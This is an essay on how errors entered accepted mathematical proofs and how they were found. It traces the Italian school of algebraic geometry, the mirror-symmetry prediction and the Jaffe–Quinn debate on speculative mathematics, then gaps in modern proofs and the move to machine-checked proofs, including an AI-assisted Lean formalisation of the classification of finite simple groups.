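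Mumford traced the assumption to a 1934 paper, so the correction took at least 34 years. He also often found it hard to tell which of Severi's results depended on the assumption, because Severi hadn't clearly marked where he used it and a reader had to go back through each argument. Even a precise definition of equivalence was difficult to find in Severi's work, and geometers argued about this at the International Congress of 1954. In 1976 mathematicians found that Enriques surfaces were counterexamples to another of Severi's claims about equivalent points.

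The refutation also led to new research. *Chow groups are finite dimensional, in some sense* (2005) looks for a weaker kind of finiteness that could still hold.

### Families of plane curves: true, but unproved for 65 years

In 1921, Severi exposed the flaw in the completeness proofs. That same year he published an argument about plane curves that cross themselves a fixed number of times, and it also had a gap.

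Such curves can form more than one family. A curve of degree 4 with three crossings may be a single curve, or a line together with a curve of degree 3, which the line meets in three points. Each type has 11 free parameters, so neither is a special case of the other. Severi claimed that only one family remains for each degree and number of crossings if you leave out the curves that split into pieces. Geometers call such a family irreducible.

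Severi planned to move any such curve until it broke up into straight lines, and then to study how the lines could join up again. For degree 3, the lines form a triangle with three crossings. If you smooth out two crossings, you get a single curve that crosses itself once. Whichever crossing you keep, you get the same family, because moving the lines around swaps the crossings.

The second half of the plan worked, but in the first half Severi hadn't properly shown that every family contains curves that can break up into lines. Harris proved Severi's claim over the complex numbers in *On the Severi problem* (1986), 65 years after Severi published it.

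Severi used his results on families of curves to give an algebraic proof of Riemann's existence theorem, a basic result about which curves exist. Mathematicians already had an analytic proof, so the gap put Severi's proof in doubt but not the theorem. A separate argument also limited the damage in the case of the completeness theorem, but the theory of zero-cycles had none to fall back on.

### Rebuilding the subject

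The repair began while the school was still active. In the 1920s the Dutch mathematician Bartel van der Waerden used the new abstract algebra to define what "general" means. On the parabola y = x², for example, a "generic point" is (t, t²), where t is a symbol with no particular value. A polynomial equation that holds at this point holds at every point of the parabola, and one that fails there can hold at only a few special points. Van der Waerden also found precise conditions under which the number of intersections stays the same when shapes move.

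Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the school's work in a 1935 book and explained where several proofs failed. He then rebuilt large parts of the theory using commutative algebra, the study of systems with addition and multiplication.

André Weil wanted to apply geometry to number theory, where coordinates may come from a finite set such as the remainders after division by a prime p. You can't slide a curve continuously through a finite set of positions, so the Italians' arguments about moving curves made no sense there. Weil needed algebraic replacements, and in 1946 he published a book of new foundations. He used these foundations to prove a result that the Italian school could not have stated in its own language. A smooth, complete curve of genus g over these remainders has between p + 1 − 2g√p and p + 1 + 2g√p points. For g = 2 and p = 101, that means between 62 and 142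 points.

Grothendieck's schemes then covered ordinary surfaces, finite number systems and infinitesimal steps in one theory. In rebuilding the subject, mathematicians also named things that the Italians had used without naming. Mumford gives the example of functions on a curve that can't be extended to the surface around it. The Italians knew that such functions existed, but never treated the obstruction as an object to study. Jean-Pierre Serre borrowed a name for it from topology, H¹, and the irregularity q turned out to be the size of one such H¹. This made large parts of the classical theory much more systematic. In the 1970s William Fulton and Robert MacPherson also gave the old intersection calculations a rigorous basis.

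One drawback of the change was that younger mathematicians stopped looking for good ideas in the old papers. Mumford writes that during his education he assumed the Italians had been hopelessly stuck on the completeness theorem. He recognised how close Enriques had come to proving it only after two historians wrote to him about Enriques's work from the 1930s.

### What went wrong with the school

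De Toffoli and Fontanari put much of the blame for the school's errors on its standards. Their first paper uses Enriques's distinction between small-scale and large-scale rigour. An argument has small-scale rigour if a reader can break it into steps and check each one. Large-scale rigour concerns how the main ideas fit together and relate to the rest of the subject. The Italians were strong on large-scale rigour, but their readers often couldn't check the steps, so errors went unnoticed.

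Their later paper adds that a mathematical community works well when the proofs it accepts are reliably rigorous. Disputes then end quickly because a critic can point to the faulty step. Enriques and Severi eventually conceded errors in particular proofs, but another faulty proof of the same theorem would follow. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn later used the school as a cautionary tale about speculative mathematics.

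Severi's behaviour made the problem worse. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018) judge in *Francesco Severi* that he became overconfident and less careful after the First World War. He was also powerful, and few Italian colleagues were in a good position to correct him. From 1939 he was president for life of Italy's national institute for advanced mathematics, which he had founded. When Segre sent him a draft history of Italian geometry, Severi complained that it undervalued him, and called himself the only living Italian algebraic geometer who had created a school. At the 1954 Congress, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted his talk so often that he couldn't finish it.

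Mumford's account of Enriques supports a different explanation, that the school's standards were workable until its intuitions went beyond the definitions it had. Mumford compares Enriques's rigour with Leibniz's and says that Enriques's intuitions never seemed to fail him. If the main trouble was missing definitions, stricter refereeing in 1904 would have delayed a true theorem without producing the tools to prove it.

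This explanation fits the completeness theorem well, but not the theory of zero-cycles. Severi could have tested his assumption with a method he had invented himself, and he had enough algebra to say which results depended on it. It is also harder to blame standards for the end of the school because Italy's racial laws of 1938 removed Enriques and Segre from their university posts.

De Toffoli and Fontanari think speculation is acceptable if authors label it, and they contrast Severi with Enriques, who warned readers about weak points in his last book. The contrast is slightly overstated, because Enriques had called his infinitesimal argument "fully rigorous". Castelnuovo, who edited the book after Enriques's death, added the warning that this argument had many gaps. Authors can label only the gaps they see, so someone else has to look for the rest.

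Demanding a complete geometric proof from Enriques in 1904 would have meant waiting for Grothendieck. But a referee in 1934 could reasonably have asked Severi to state his finiteness assumption as a conjecture and list the results that used it. That would have added a few pages and saved later geometers from working out which of his theorems they could still trust.

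## Mirror symmetry and the dispute over speculative mathematics

In 1991 four physicists used an unproved idea from string theory to predict the answer to a counting problem in algebraic geometry. Two mathematicians had computed the same number by an established method and got a different answer, but the physicists were right. Over the next few years mathematicians proved the physicists' formula and argued about how much unproved reasoning to accept in their subject.

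### Counting curves on a quintic threefold

A quintic threefold is the set of solutions to one equation of degree 5 in four-dimensional space. As in the Italian school's work, the coordinates are complex numbers and the space includes points at infinity. The problem is to count the rational curves of each degree on a typical quintic. You can trace out a rational curve with polynomials in one parameter, and the highest power you need is its degree. Lines have degree 1 and conics have degree 2.

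A rough count, which *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) sets as an exercise, suggests that the answer should be finite. Each point has five coordinates, including an extra one to allow for points at infinity, and multiplying all five by the same number gives the same point. A curve of degree d is therefore given by five polynomials with d + 1 coefficients each, or 5d + 5 numbers. Four of these don't affect the curve, because one only rescales the coordinates and three only change the parameter. That leaves 5d + 1 free choices. Substituting the curve into the quintic's equation gives a polynomial of degree 5d, and all 5d + 1 coefficients of that polynomial must be zero for the curve to lie on the quintic, so there are as many conditions as free choices.

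Finding the numbers is much harder. According to Pandharipande's *Rational curves on hypersurfaces (after A. Givental)* (1998), Hermann Schubert found in the nineteenth century that a typical quintic contains 2,875 lines, and Sheldon Katz later counted 609,250 conics. Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme wrote a computer program to count the curves of degree 3. Every degree needed its own calculation, and mathematicians knew of no pattern connecting the answers.

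### How the physicists got every degree at once

In string theory, space has extra dimensions curled up into a small shape, such as a quintic threefold. Physicists had found evidence that two very different shapes can produce exactly the same physics, and they called this mirror symmetry. The quintic has one parameter that controls its size and 101 that control its shape, while its mirror has 101 for size and one for shape.

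This exchange is useful because some quantities are hard to calculate on one side and easy on the other. One such quantity depends on the quintic's size and includes a correction from every rational curve. On the mirror, the same quantity depends only on the shape, and physicists could calculate it from a differential equation that doesn't involve curves. *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010) describes this as using classical geometry on the mirror to simulate difficult quantum corrections on the quintic.

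Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes did this calculation. Let n_d be the number of rational curves of degree d, and let q be a variable that depends on the quintic's size. They proposed that the quantity has the form

K(q) = 5 + Σ n_d d³ q^d/(1 − q^d) = 5 + n₁q + (n₁ + 8n₂)q² + (n₁ + 27n₃)q³ + …

The mirror gave

K(q) = 5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

Matching the two series gives n₁ = 2,875, the known number of lines. Then n₂ is (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8 = 609,250, the known number of conics, and n₃ is (8,564,575,000 − 2,875)/27 = 317,206,375. Each further term gives the count for the next degree.

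Pandharipande gives an equivalent recipe that is simple enough to do by hand for lines. Expand this fraction in powers of H:

(5H + 1)(5H + 2)(5H + 3)(5H + 4)(5H + 5)/(H + 1)⁵ = 120 + 770H + 575H² + …

Five times 575 is 2,875. Higher degrees also require similar fractions with more factors and a change of variable, which uses the other coefficients.

The physicists had not proved that K(q) has the form they proposed. *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, Morrison's guide for mathematicians at the time, explains that a full derivation from field theory seemed too hard, so the physicists used a rough one based on some assumptions. Their main evidence was divisibility. If the proposed form is right, subtracting 2,875 from the second coefficient must give a multiple of 8, and subtracting it from the third must give a multiple of 27. The tests get stricter with each degree.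 An arbitrary whole number would pass the first test one time in 8 and the second one time in 27, but every coefficient they checked passed.

This was good evidence that the numbers had some hidden structure, but weaker evidence that they counted curves. Mirror symmetry was also hard to state. Morrison points out that the simplest version is false, because some shapes have no shape parameters, so their mirrors would have no size parameters, which is impossible. A version that might be true had to be limited to "most pairs".

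### Two answers for degree 3

*Forgotten Motives* (Manin, 2014) quotes the physicist Brian Greene's account of what happened next. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1991, Candelas announced 317,206,375. Ellingsrud and Strømme announced 2,682,549,425, more than eight times as many. Physicists and mathematicians debated for days who was right. About a month later, participants received an e-mail headed "Physics Wins!" Ellingsrud and Strømme had found an error in their code, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

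The mathematicians' method was more rigorous, but it couldn't guarantee the output of a program that nobody had fully checked. The physicists' prediction gave Ellingsrud and Strømme a strong reason to look for a bug. If the physicists had waited for a proof before announcing their number, the mathematicians' incorrect number might have entered the literature as the established answer.

Agreement between two such different methods was also much better evidence than either result alone. Morrison's guide has a sentence about apparent difficulties with n₃, followed by "Not any more!!"

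### Proving the formula

Before anyone could prove the formula for every degree, mathematicians had to define what it counted. Some degree-5 curves on a typical quintic cross themselves, and nobody could rule out continuous families of curves in higher degrees, which would make the ordinary count infinite. In 1994 Yongbin Ruan and Gang Tian, and independently Maxim Kontsevich, proposed ways to define a "virtual number" of curves that makes sense even if such families exist. According to Pandharipande, the virtual number equals the ordinary count at least up to degree 9.

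Kontsevich, in *Enumeration of rational curves via torus actions*, also showed how to calculate these numbers. You can stretch the surrounding space along each coordinate separately. Raoul Bott's formula turns a count involving every possible curve into a sum over the few arrangements that this stretching leaves in place. These arrangements are made of lines joining five special points, so the sum runs over diagrams of dots and links. Kontsevich's computer took five minutes to find the degree-4 number, 242,467,530,000, which the physicists had already predicted. Ellingsrud and Strømme (1994), in *Bott's formula and enumerative geometry*, used the same formula to compute the degree-3 number, which also matched the prediction.

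There are far too many diagrams for this to work one degree at a time. Bertram, in *Another way to enumerate rational curves with torus actions*, judges the sums unmanageable after degree 4. In 1996 Givental handled all degrees together in *Equivariant Gromov-Witten Invariants* and announced a proof of the physicists' formula. Bong Lian, Kefeng Liu and Shing-Tung Yau proved it again in 1997 in *Mirror Principle I*, where they wrote that it was "not clear" how Givental's approach gave a complete proof. The following year Pandharipande worked through Givental's argument in detail, modified parts of it, and concluded that it did give a complete proof. By then nobody seriously doubted the formula, so the disagreement was mostly about who had finished the proof first.

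### Jaffe and Quinn's proposal

The prediction was one of many results that string theorists were bringing to mathematics, and some mathematicians had begun to imitate their style. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical Mathematics*, thought this could be very good or very bad for the subject. They compared proof in mathematics with experiment in physics. String theorists had no experiments to test their ideas, so mathematicians had taken over the testing, but the two groups had no agreed rules for working together.

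Jaffe and Quinn value speculation. They list conjectures that inspired whole fields, including the Riemann hypothesis, and note that everyone knew these were unproved and that most of the credit would go to whoever proved them. The trouble starts when an author presents a speculation as an established result and takes the credit. Jaffe and Quinn cite the Italian geometers as one cautionary example.

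Another warning comes from Jaffe's own work. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced that phase transitions, abrupt changes like the freezing of water, occur in certain quantum field theories. Jaffe was working on the same problem with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. When no proof had appeared two years later, the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

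Jaffe and Quinn think unlabelled speculation does damage in two main ways. First, it misleads readers. Mathematicians can build on journal papers quickly because those papers are nearly always sound, and even a small proportion of serious errors would force everyone to spend much more time checking. Readers can cope with a few exceptions, such as the physicist Edward Witten's papers, but "it is large numbers that are a disaster". OpenAI's 722 manuscripts have since made this concern more pressing.

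Second, it can create what they call a dead area. Mathematicians rarely give credit twice for the same result. Someone who proves X's conjecture gets credit for a theorem, but someone who does the same work to fill in the details of X's theorem gets very little. Good mathematicians therefore avoid the problem, and the missing proof often arrives much later as a by-product of other work.

They propose that an author without a complete proof should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally, the title should contain a word such as "speculative", so that the warning also appears in citations. They want journals to publish research announcements only as summaries of full papers they have already accepted. Authors should either supply complete proofs or agree that "a major share" of the credit will go to the rigorous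 work.

### Which claims can readers trust?

The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* printed replies from more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists in 1994. In *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, the geometer Michael Atiyah (1994) agreed that it is important to distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments but found the proposal's tone "too authoritarian". He thought that new ideas are usually dubious while people are creating them, and that a subject that can't tolerate this condemns itself to "an arthritic old age". He wanted mathematicians to be more like buccaneers at this stage. He compared the physicists' formulas with the work of Euler and Srinivasa Ramanujan, which he thought mathematics would have been poorer without.

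Jaffe and Quinn, in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, answer that suppressing speculation would have this effect, but labeling it as speculation would not. Their position is the stronger one, because Candelas and his colleagues had openly described part of their argument as an assumption, and mathematicians still took it seriously.

The two sides disagreed more substantially about how reliable heuristic work is. In the same set of replies, the mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz suggested that a good mathematician working heuristically is probably no less reliable than an average one working rigorously. The Berkeley episode fits his claim, but people retell it because the heuristic method gave the right answer. The failed announcement by Dobrushin and Minlos is less famous. Neither side counted how often each kind of work goes wrong.

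Schwarz also thought that the word "conjecture" covered too many kinds of claims. In 1987 he had guessed that quantum field theory could produce the Jones polynomial, a formula that helps tell knots apart. A year later Witten gave a detailed heuristic derivation. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rules, both the guess and the derivation would be conjectures. Schwarz instead proposed a scale running from complete proofs, through proofs whose gaps need no essentially new ideas, to heuristic arguments that the author's methods can't make rigorous. This improves on the original proposal because readers can see how much work remains.

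The historian Jeremy Gray supported honest labelling but doubted that it would prevent the worst cases, because as far as he knew, every author in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had tried to publish correct statements. Enriques likewise called an argument with many gaps fully rigorous. Gray also worried that if journals accepted labelled speculation, talented mathematicians might publish before trying as hard as they could to find a proof.

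Labels work well when authors know what they haven't proved. *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic* (Katz and Morrison, 2022) offers a conjecture with "a plausibility argument rather than a proof", and explains that its curve counts do not depend on the conjecture. Severi's readers needed this kind of information and had to work it out for themselves.

### Who gets the credit?

The dispute about credit was partly about fairness. Atiyah thought André Weil deserved a lot of credit for the conjectures that Grothendieck and Pierre Deligne later proved. He also cited William Hodge, whose proof of his main theorem was faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but mathematicians still give Hodge the credit for the idea. Schwarz objected to any fixed division of credit. He wrote that in some areas of physics the rigorous proof is a hundred times harder than the heuristic argument, while in other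 cases a careful student could complete it.

Jaffe and Quinn also make a factual claim about credit, that claiming a result too early discourages other people from proving it. David Bessis gives an example from his own career in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026). He found what he considers his best theorem on the morning of a conference talk in Lausanne. He had already left academia to start a machine-learning company and knew he wouldn't have time to write a proof, so he added the result as an informal remark at the bottom of his last slide. He hoped that a young mathematician would work it out properly, but nobody did. He now thinks that announcing it "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

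Bessis didn't label the result as a theorem, so better labelling would probably not have helped. He would have needed to tell people that whoever proved it could have the credit. Also, hardly anyone may have noticed his remark on the last slide.

The quintic prediction, by contrast, attracted mathematicians. The physicists offered a formula for every degree, mathematicians treated it as a conjecture, and several of the best geometers competed to prove it. Givental and the team of Lian, Liu and Yau could each expect credit for a theorem of their own. This supports Jaffe and Quinn's view that a bold claim attracts people if they can still earn credit for proving it.

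### What is a proof for?

Jaffe and Quinn had also criticised the topologist William Thurston. They described his geometrisation theorem as a "grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints", which had become a roadblock for many researchers because he never fully published the proof. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers of his famous reply often forget this context. In that reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston argues that mathematicians exist to advance human understanding of mathematics rather than to produce theorems, and he compares two periods of his career to explain why.

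The first was his work on foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly. For example, you can divide the surface of a doughnut into circles, but any attempt to divide a sphere into curves leaves at least one point where they don't fit together smoothly. Thurston quickly proved several major theorems, including one that determines which spaces have foliations. He published the most important ones in conventional papers. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records that this work won him the Veblen Prize in 1976.

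Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field. People advised students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He insists that plenty of good questions remained, but his papers relied on background that few readers had. This made the subject hard to learn, and other mathematicians saw little chance of proving important theorems of their own.

Thurston took a different approach to three-dimensional spaces. Around the late 1970s he conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and he proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds. He put most of his effort into teaching the background. He sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he joined a 1980 workshop for specialists from several fields. He could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes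 but needed an hour with analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true.

Thurston was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, which left room for others to find and publish their own proofs, and the field flourished. In 1994 he expected the full conjecture to need a new method, and Grigori Perelman used one to prove it in 2002 and 2003.

Foliations fit Jaffe and Quinn's argument poorly, because Thurston published his main proofs and mislabelled nothing, yet mathematicians still left. Complete proofs are evidently not enough to keep people in a field. But both stories come from Thurston's own account of his career, and he changed several things at once. The mathematician Armand Borel thought it likely that a lack of solid proofs had harmed Thurston's programme. Thurston denied that he wanted to weaken standards of proof, and admitted that he should have published more.

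Jaffe and Quinn replied that Thurston was too gifted to judge what ordinary readers need. Mathematicians who can talk to him or reconstruct his reasoning can do without a written proof, but those working far from the main centres, or a generation later, usually can't. The two sides also drew opposite lessons from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston noted that experts believed it because of its main ideas, long before they could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the following year. The experts had been right about the strategy, but in 1993 there was no complete proof for others to rely on.

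The same difference appears in mirror symmetry. Proofs of the quintic formula established that the physicists' numbers were right, but Pandharipande noted in 1998 that these proofs never used the mirror. They therefore didn't explain why a calculation on one shape should count curves on another. By 1994, so many numbers had already matched that Schwarz found it almost impossible to doubt the predictions, but he thought mathematicians and physicists would still want to know why they were right. A later programme called homological mirror symmetry is an attempt to find a deeper explanation.

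Bessis sides with Thurston about what mathematics is for. His second example is an unpublished preprint of his own, which contained another favourite theorem but left out hundreds of pages of routine preliminaries. Other researchers cited it dozens of times anyway, and a 700-page book later adopted its definitions and filled in much of what was missing. He thinks the definitions were the real achievement. He argues that mathematicians could reward theorems instead of definitions for so long because proving a hard theorem usually required a new concept. AI systems can now prove theorems without developing concepts that anyone else can use, so he no longer thinks a solved problem is good evidence of a new idea.

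## Gaps in accepted modern proofs and the move to machine checking

Jaffe and Quinn assumed that mathematicians could usually trust journal papers. In 1993, the year their article appeared, seminar groups began studying a new paper by the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky. The paper's key lemma was false, but several groups used the paper in their own work over the next few years without noticing.

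### Voevodsky's two mistakes

The paper belonged to motivic cohomology, which attaches algebraic invariants to shapes given by polynomial equations, much as topology counts the holes in ordinary shapes. In *Univalent Foundations*, a lecture about his own career, Voevodsky (2014) recounts that Spencer Bloch's groundbreaking 1986 paper in the same field had a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1, which left almost all of the paper's claims unsupported. A new proof, which replaced one paragraph with 30 pages, became public only in 1993. Voevodsky, Andrei Suslin and Eric Friedlander had found a way around Bloch's lemma, but it relied on Voevodsky's own faulty lemma.

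Voevodsky found the error in 1999 or 2000, while he was lecturing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. He couldn't save the lemma as stated, but he proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for every application. The corrected argument came out in 2006. He had won a Fields Medal in 2002, partly for motivic cohomology (Grayson, 2018, *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*).

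Voevodsky said, "This story got me scared." He didn't think it was an accident. In his view, mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct.

Voevodsky's other mistake was older, and he took much longer to accept it. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof of an idea of Grothendieck's about describing shapes by algebra. An ∞-groupoid records a shape's points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations of those deformations, and so on. They claimed that "strict" ∞-groupoids, in which the rules for combining these pieces hold as exact equations, can describe every shape up to continuous deformation.

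In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that it can't even describe an ordinary sphere. Take two deformations, a and b, of a path that never leaves its starting point. You can combine them side by side, written a ∗₀ b, or one after the other, written a ∗₁ b. Strictness requires

(a ∗₀ b) ∗₁ (c ∗₀ d) = (a ∗₁ c) ∗₀ (b ∗₁ d)

Now let e be the deformation that does nothing. Then

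a ∗₁ b = (a ∗₀ e) ∗₁ (e ∗₀ b) = (a ∗₁ e) ∗₀ (e ∗₁ b) = a ∗₀ b

a ∗₁ b = (e ∗₀ a) ∗₁ (b ∗₀ e) = (e ∗₁ b) ∗₀ (a ∗₁ e) = b ∗₀ a

So a ∗₀ b and b ∗₀ a are exactly equal. On a real sphere, you can swap a and b only by sliding them around each other. The way they slide carries information about the sphere, which the exact equation loses.

Kapranov and Voevodsky had considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. By 2012 specialists were treating Simpson's result as proved, as in *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012), but Voevodsky was sure until the autumn of 2013 that his and Kapranov's theorem was correct. He gives two reasons. First, Simpson had a counterexample but couldn't find the faulty step, so the error might have been in either paper. Second, Kapranov and Voevodsky already had strong reputations, and although other researchers avoided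 their theorem, nobody challenged them on it.

This avoidance limited the damage, since hardly anything relied on the false theorem. *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) still called the location of the faulty step unclear. A sequel, *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), traced the main problem to the diagrams that specify how to glue many pieces together. These diagrams are more complicated than Kapranov and Voevodsky had thought. Simpson suspected that Kapranov and Voevodsky's method proves something close to the original claim if the "do nothing" steps obey looser rules, and mathematicians have been working on that conjecture since.

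Around 2000, Voevodsky was developing a new kind of higher-dimensional mathematics. Errors in much simpler arguments had taken years to find, and he worried about who would catch his mistakes in the new work. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, he estimated that a mathematician's work was 5% creative insight and 95% checking their own results, and thought the most original ideas needed the most checking. He largely gave up curiosity-driven research and looked for a practical proof assistant, but found none. He then developed a new foundation for mathematics, designed for people and computers to use together. Part of it reverses the idea behind the false 1991 paper by using shapes to describe mathematics in general. By 2014 he was doing his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer worried constantly about mistakes.

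### Counting curves in symplectic geometry

Symplectic geometry grew out of the spaces that physicists use to record positions and momenta together. Many of its theorems depend on counting curves, as the quintic formula did. Algebra can define the count on the quintic, but a general symplectic space has no polynomial equations, so geometers count solutions of a differential equation instead.

This works only if the solutions are cleanly separated. The curve y = x² touches the x-axis at one point without crossing it. If you lower the curve slightly, it crosses the axis twice, and if you raise it slightly, it misses. Counting each crossing as +1 where the curve rises and −1 where it falls gives a stable answer of 0 either way. In symplectic geometry, no single small shift separates all the solutions, so geometers have to shift many regions separately and then fit the results together.

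In 1996 Kenji Fukaya and Kaoru Ono introduced "Kuranishi structures" for this purpose and used them to announce a proof of the Arnold conjecture, which gives a minimum number of starting states to which certain motions must return. The paper was hard to read. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) reports that some geometers tried to read it and gave up, others heard about their difficulties and never started, and most of the field moved to problems that didn't need the method.

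In a 2009 lecture, Katrin Wehrheim challenged the field to face the errors in this and other early papers. Dusa McDuff, who was in the audience, had used a similar method in a survey article ten years earlier and had "a bad conscience" about it. In *Smooth Kuranishi atlases with trivial isotropy* (McDuff and Wehrheim, 2012), they explained that the pioneers had concentrated on curves with symmetries and left more basic problems unresolved. They found the existing definitions of a Kuranishi structure "algebraically inconsistent".

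McDuff and Wehrheim also found a gap in how the regions were fitted together. When one choice of small shifts changes gradually into another, the solutions trace out paths, and the count stays the same because every path has two ends. If a path could fork, one solution might turn into two. Regions that fit together badly allow such forks, and they knew of no earlier paper that had ruled them out.

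McDuff and Wehrheim's preprint on the repair ran to more than 160 pages and covered only curves without symmetries. *Notes on Kuranishi Atlases* (2014) explains that they rewrote it as two papers and wrote a third for curves with symmetries. Fukaya and his collaborators answered the criticism with more than 400 pages. John Pardon produced a shorter alternative, and Helmut Hofer had spent 15 years on a different approach.

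Fukaya maintains that the 1996 paper was complete and had the usual amount of detail. He welcomed the objections as the first serious mathematical reaction to it in 16 years, but thought his critics' papers contained no significant new ideas. Mohammed Abouzaid, another symplectic geometer, disagrees that the paper was complete. He thinks its general approach is right but says it had a gap in a definition, which two or three rounds of good refereeing would have fixed. The objections took several hundred pages to answer, which suggests that the paper at least left out far too much for its readers.

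Most of the harm was probably in research that people didn't do. Abouzaid thinks that avoiding the problem made sense for each mathematician but was bad for the subject when 90% of them did it. The result was the kind of dead area that Jaffe and Quinn had warned about.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls can fill more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. This is the density of a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with large computer calculations, and twelve referees were assigned to check it. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review went on for years until the exhausted referees quit. The head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The full proof appeared in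 2006 without complete certification.

By then Hales had started a project to bypass referees. His team finished a formal proof in 2014, eleven years after he announced the project. It took an estimated 20 person-years of work and about half a million lines of code. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, report that the team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the "main estimate", the hardest part of the original text, and they repaired that too. But the team had rewritten the argument to make it easier to formalise, so the formal proof establishes the theorem without certifying the text that the referees read.

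The project also relied on one manual step. The team used two proof assistants, and Hales hand-translated a statement proved in one so that the team could assume it in the other. He calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

Hales turned to formal proof after refereeing failed. In 2021, according to the Simons Foundation, Peter Scholze asked for a check in Lean of his complicated new proof, and Lean users confirmed it.

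### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries that you can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Mathematicians use it to prove statements about every finite simple group by checking each entry on the list, but every such proof fails if the list is missing a group.

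Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, and two years later Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* presented it to the public as a proof 15,000 pages long. But the proof was missing the case of the quasithin groups, which are, roughly, those that resemble groups of small matrices over number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. Gorenstein had relied on a long manuscript about them by Geoffrey Mason, who never finished it. Elwes's *An enormous theorem* recounts that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004 in two books, after seven years of work. Aschbacher wrote that, "for the moment", this closed the last gap he knew of.

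The missing case could have hidden a simple group that the classification had left out. In the 1970s John Thompson, one of the leaders of the classification, reported an error in his own earlier work on another case. He had overlooked a simple group and had to add it to his main theorem.

Aschbacher's caution was justified. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a complete formal proof of the classification, about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Dozens of AI agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, wrote it in 24 days by following the original proof. The agents found many small errors in the published papers, such as typing mistakes and missing conditions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also counts 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record.

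The most serious gap concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. For a group G, O(G) is the largest normal subgroup (a piece that can be factored out) with an odd number of elements. If t is a symmetry in G that undoes itself when repeated, the elements of G that give the same result whether applied before or after t form a subgroup, C(t). G is unbalanced if, for some t, O(C(t)) doesn't lie inside O(G).

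For example, take the shuffles of seven cards that you can make with an even number of swaps. Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. Rotating cards 5, 6 and 7 before t gives the same result as rotating them after t, and these three rotations form an odd-sized piece. The full group of shuffles is simple, so its only odd-sized piece contains just the shuffle that leaves every card in place. The group is therefore unbalanced.

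The Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies unbalanced groups, and the classification of finite simple groups relies on it. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depended. Axiom also found a new proof, so the theorem still holds. But for 40 years the classification had relied on an argument with a false step, even after Aschbacher and Smith closed the known gap.

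Lean checked every step of Axiom's proof, but people still need to know that the formal statement is the classification theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has worked with Lean for years, examined this in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). About 5,600 lines of definitions have to be right, including those of the sporadic groups, and he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it.

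This is better evidence than it may seem. If a definition described the wrong group in place of a sporadic one, the list would omit the real sporadic group, the formal statement would be false, and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. A definition that was too broad would be harder to detect, because the list would still include every simple group and the theorem would only be weaker than intended. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) separately constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves their sizes, so someone could now check for this by trying to prove that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups.

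### Why did so few theorems fall?

The Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem was false, but the other main results in these cases held up, even where their proofs failed. One explanation is that mathematicians have several reasons to believe an important theorem, including that it works on examples and fits with related results. A lemma may have no use outside one proof, so nobody tests it separately. This fits Voevodsky's lemma and the 1986 assertion, which were both false although the results they supported were true. Mathematicians can also revise a lemma as often as needed to save a theorem.

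The other explanation is that few people looked for errors. Deligne, McDuff and Wehrheim found serious problems, or helped others find them, by checking arguments that many people had accepted or avoided. We also miss false theorems if we count only those that stayed in use. Researchers stopped using the Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem long before Voevodsky admitted that it was wrong, so it never became famous enough for the error to attract much attention.

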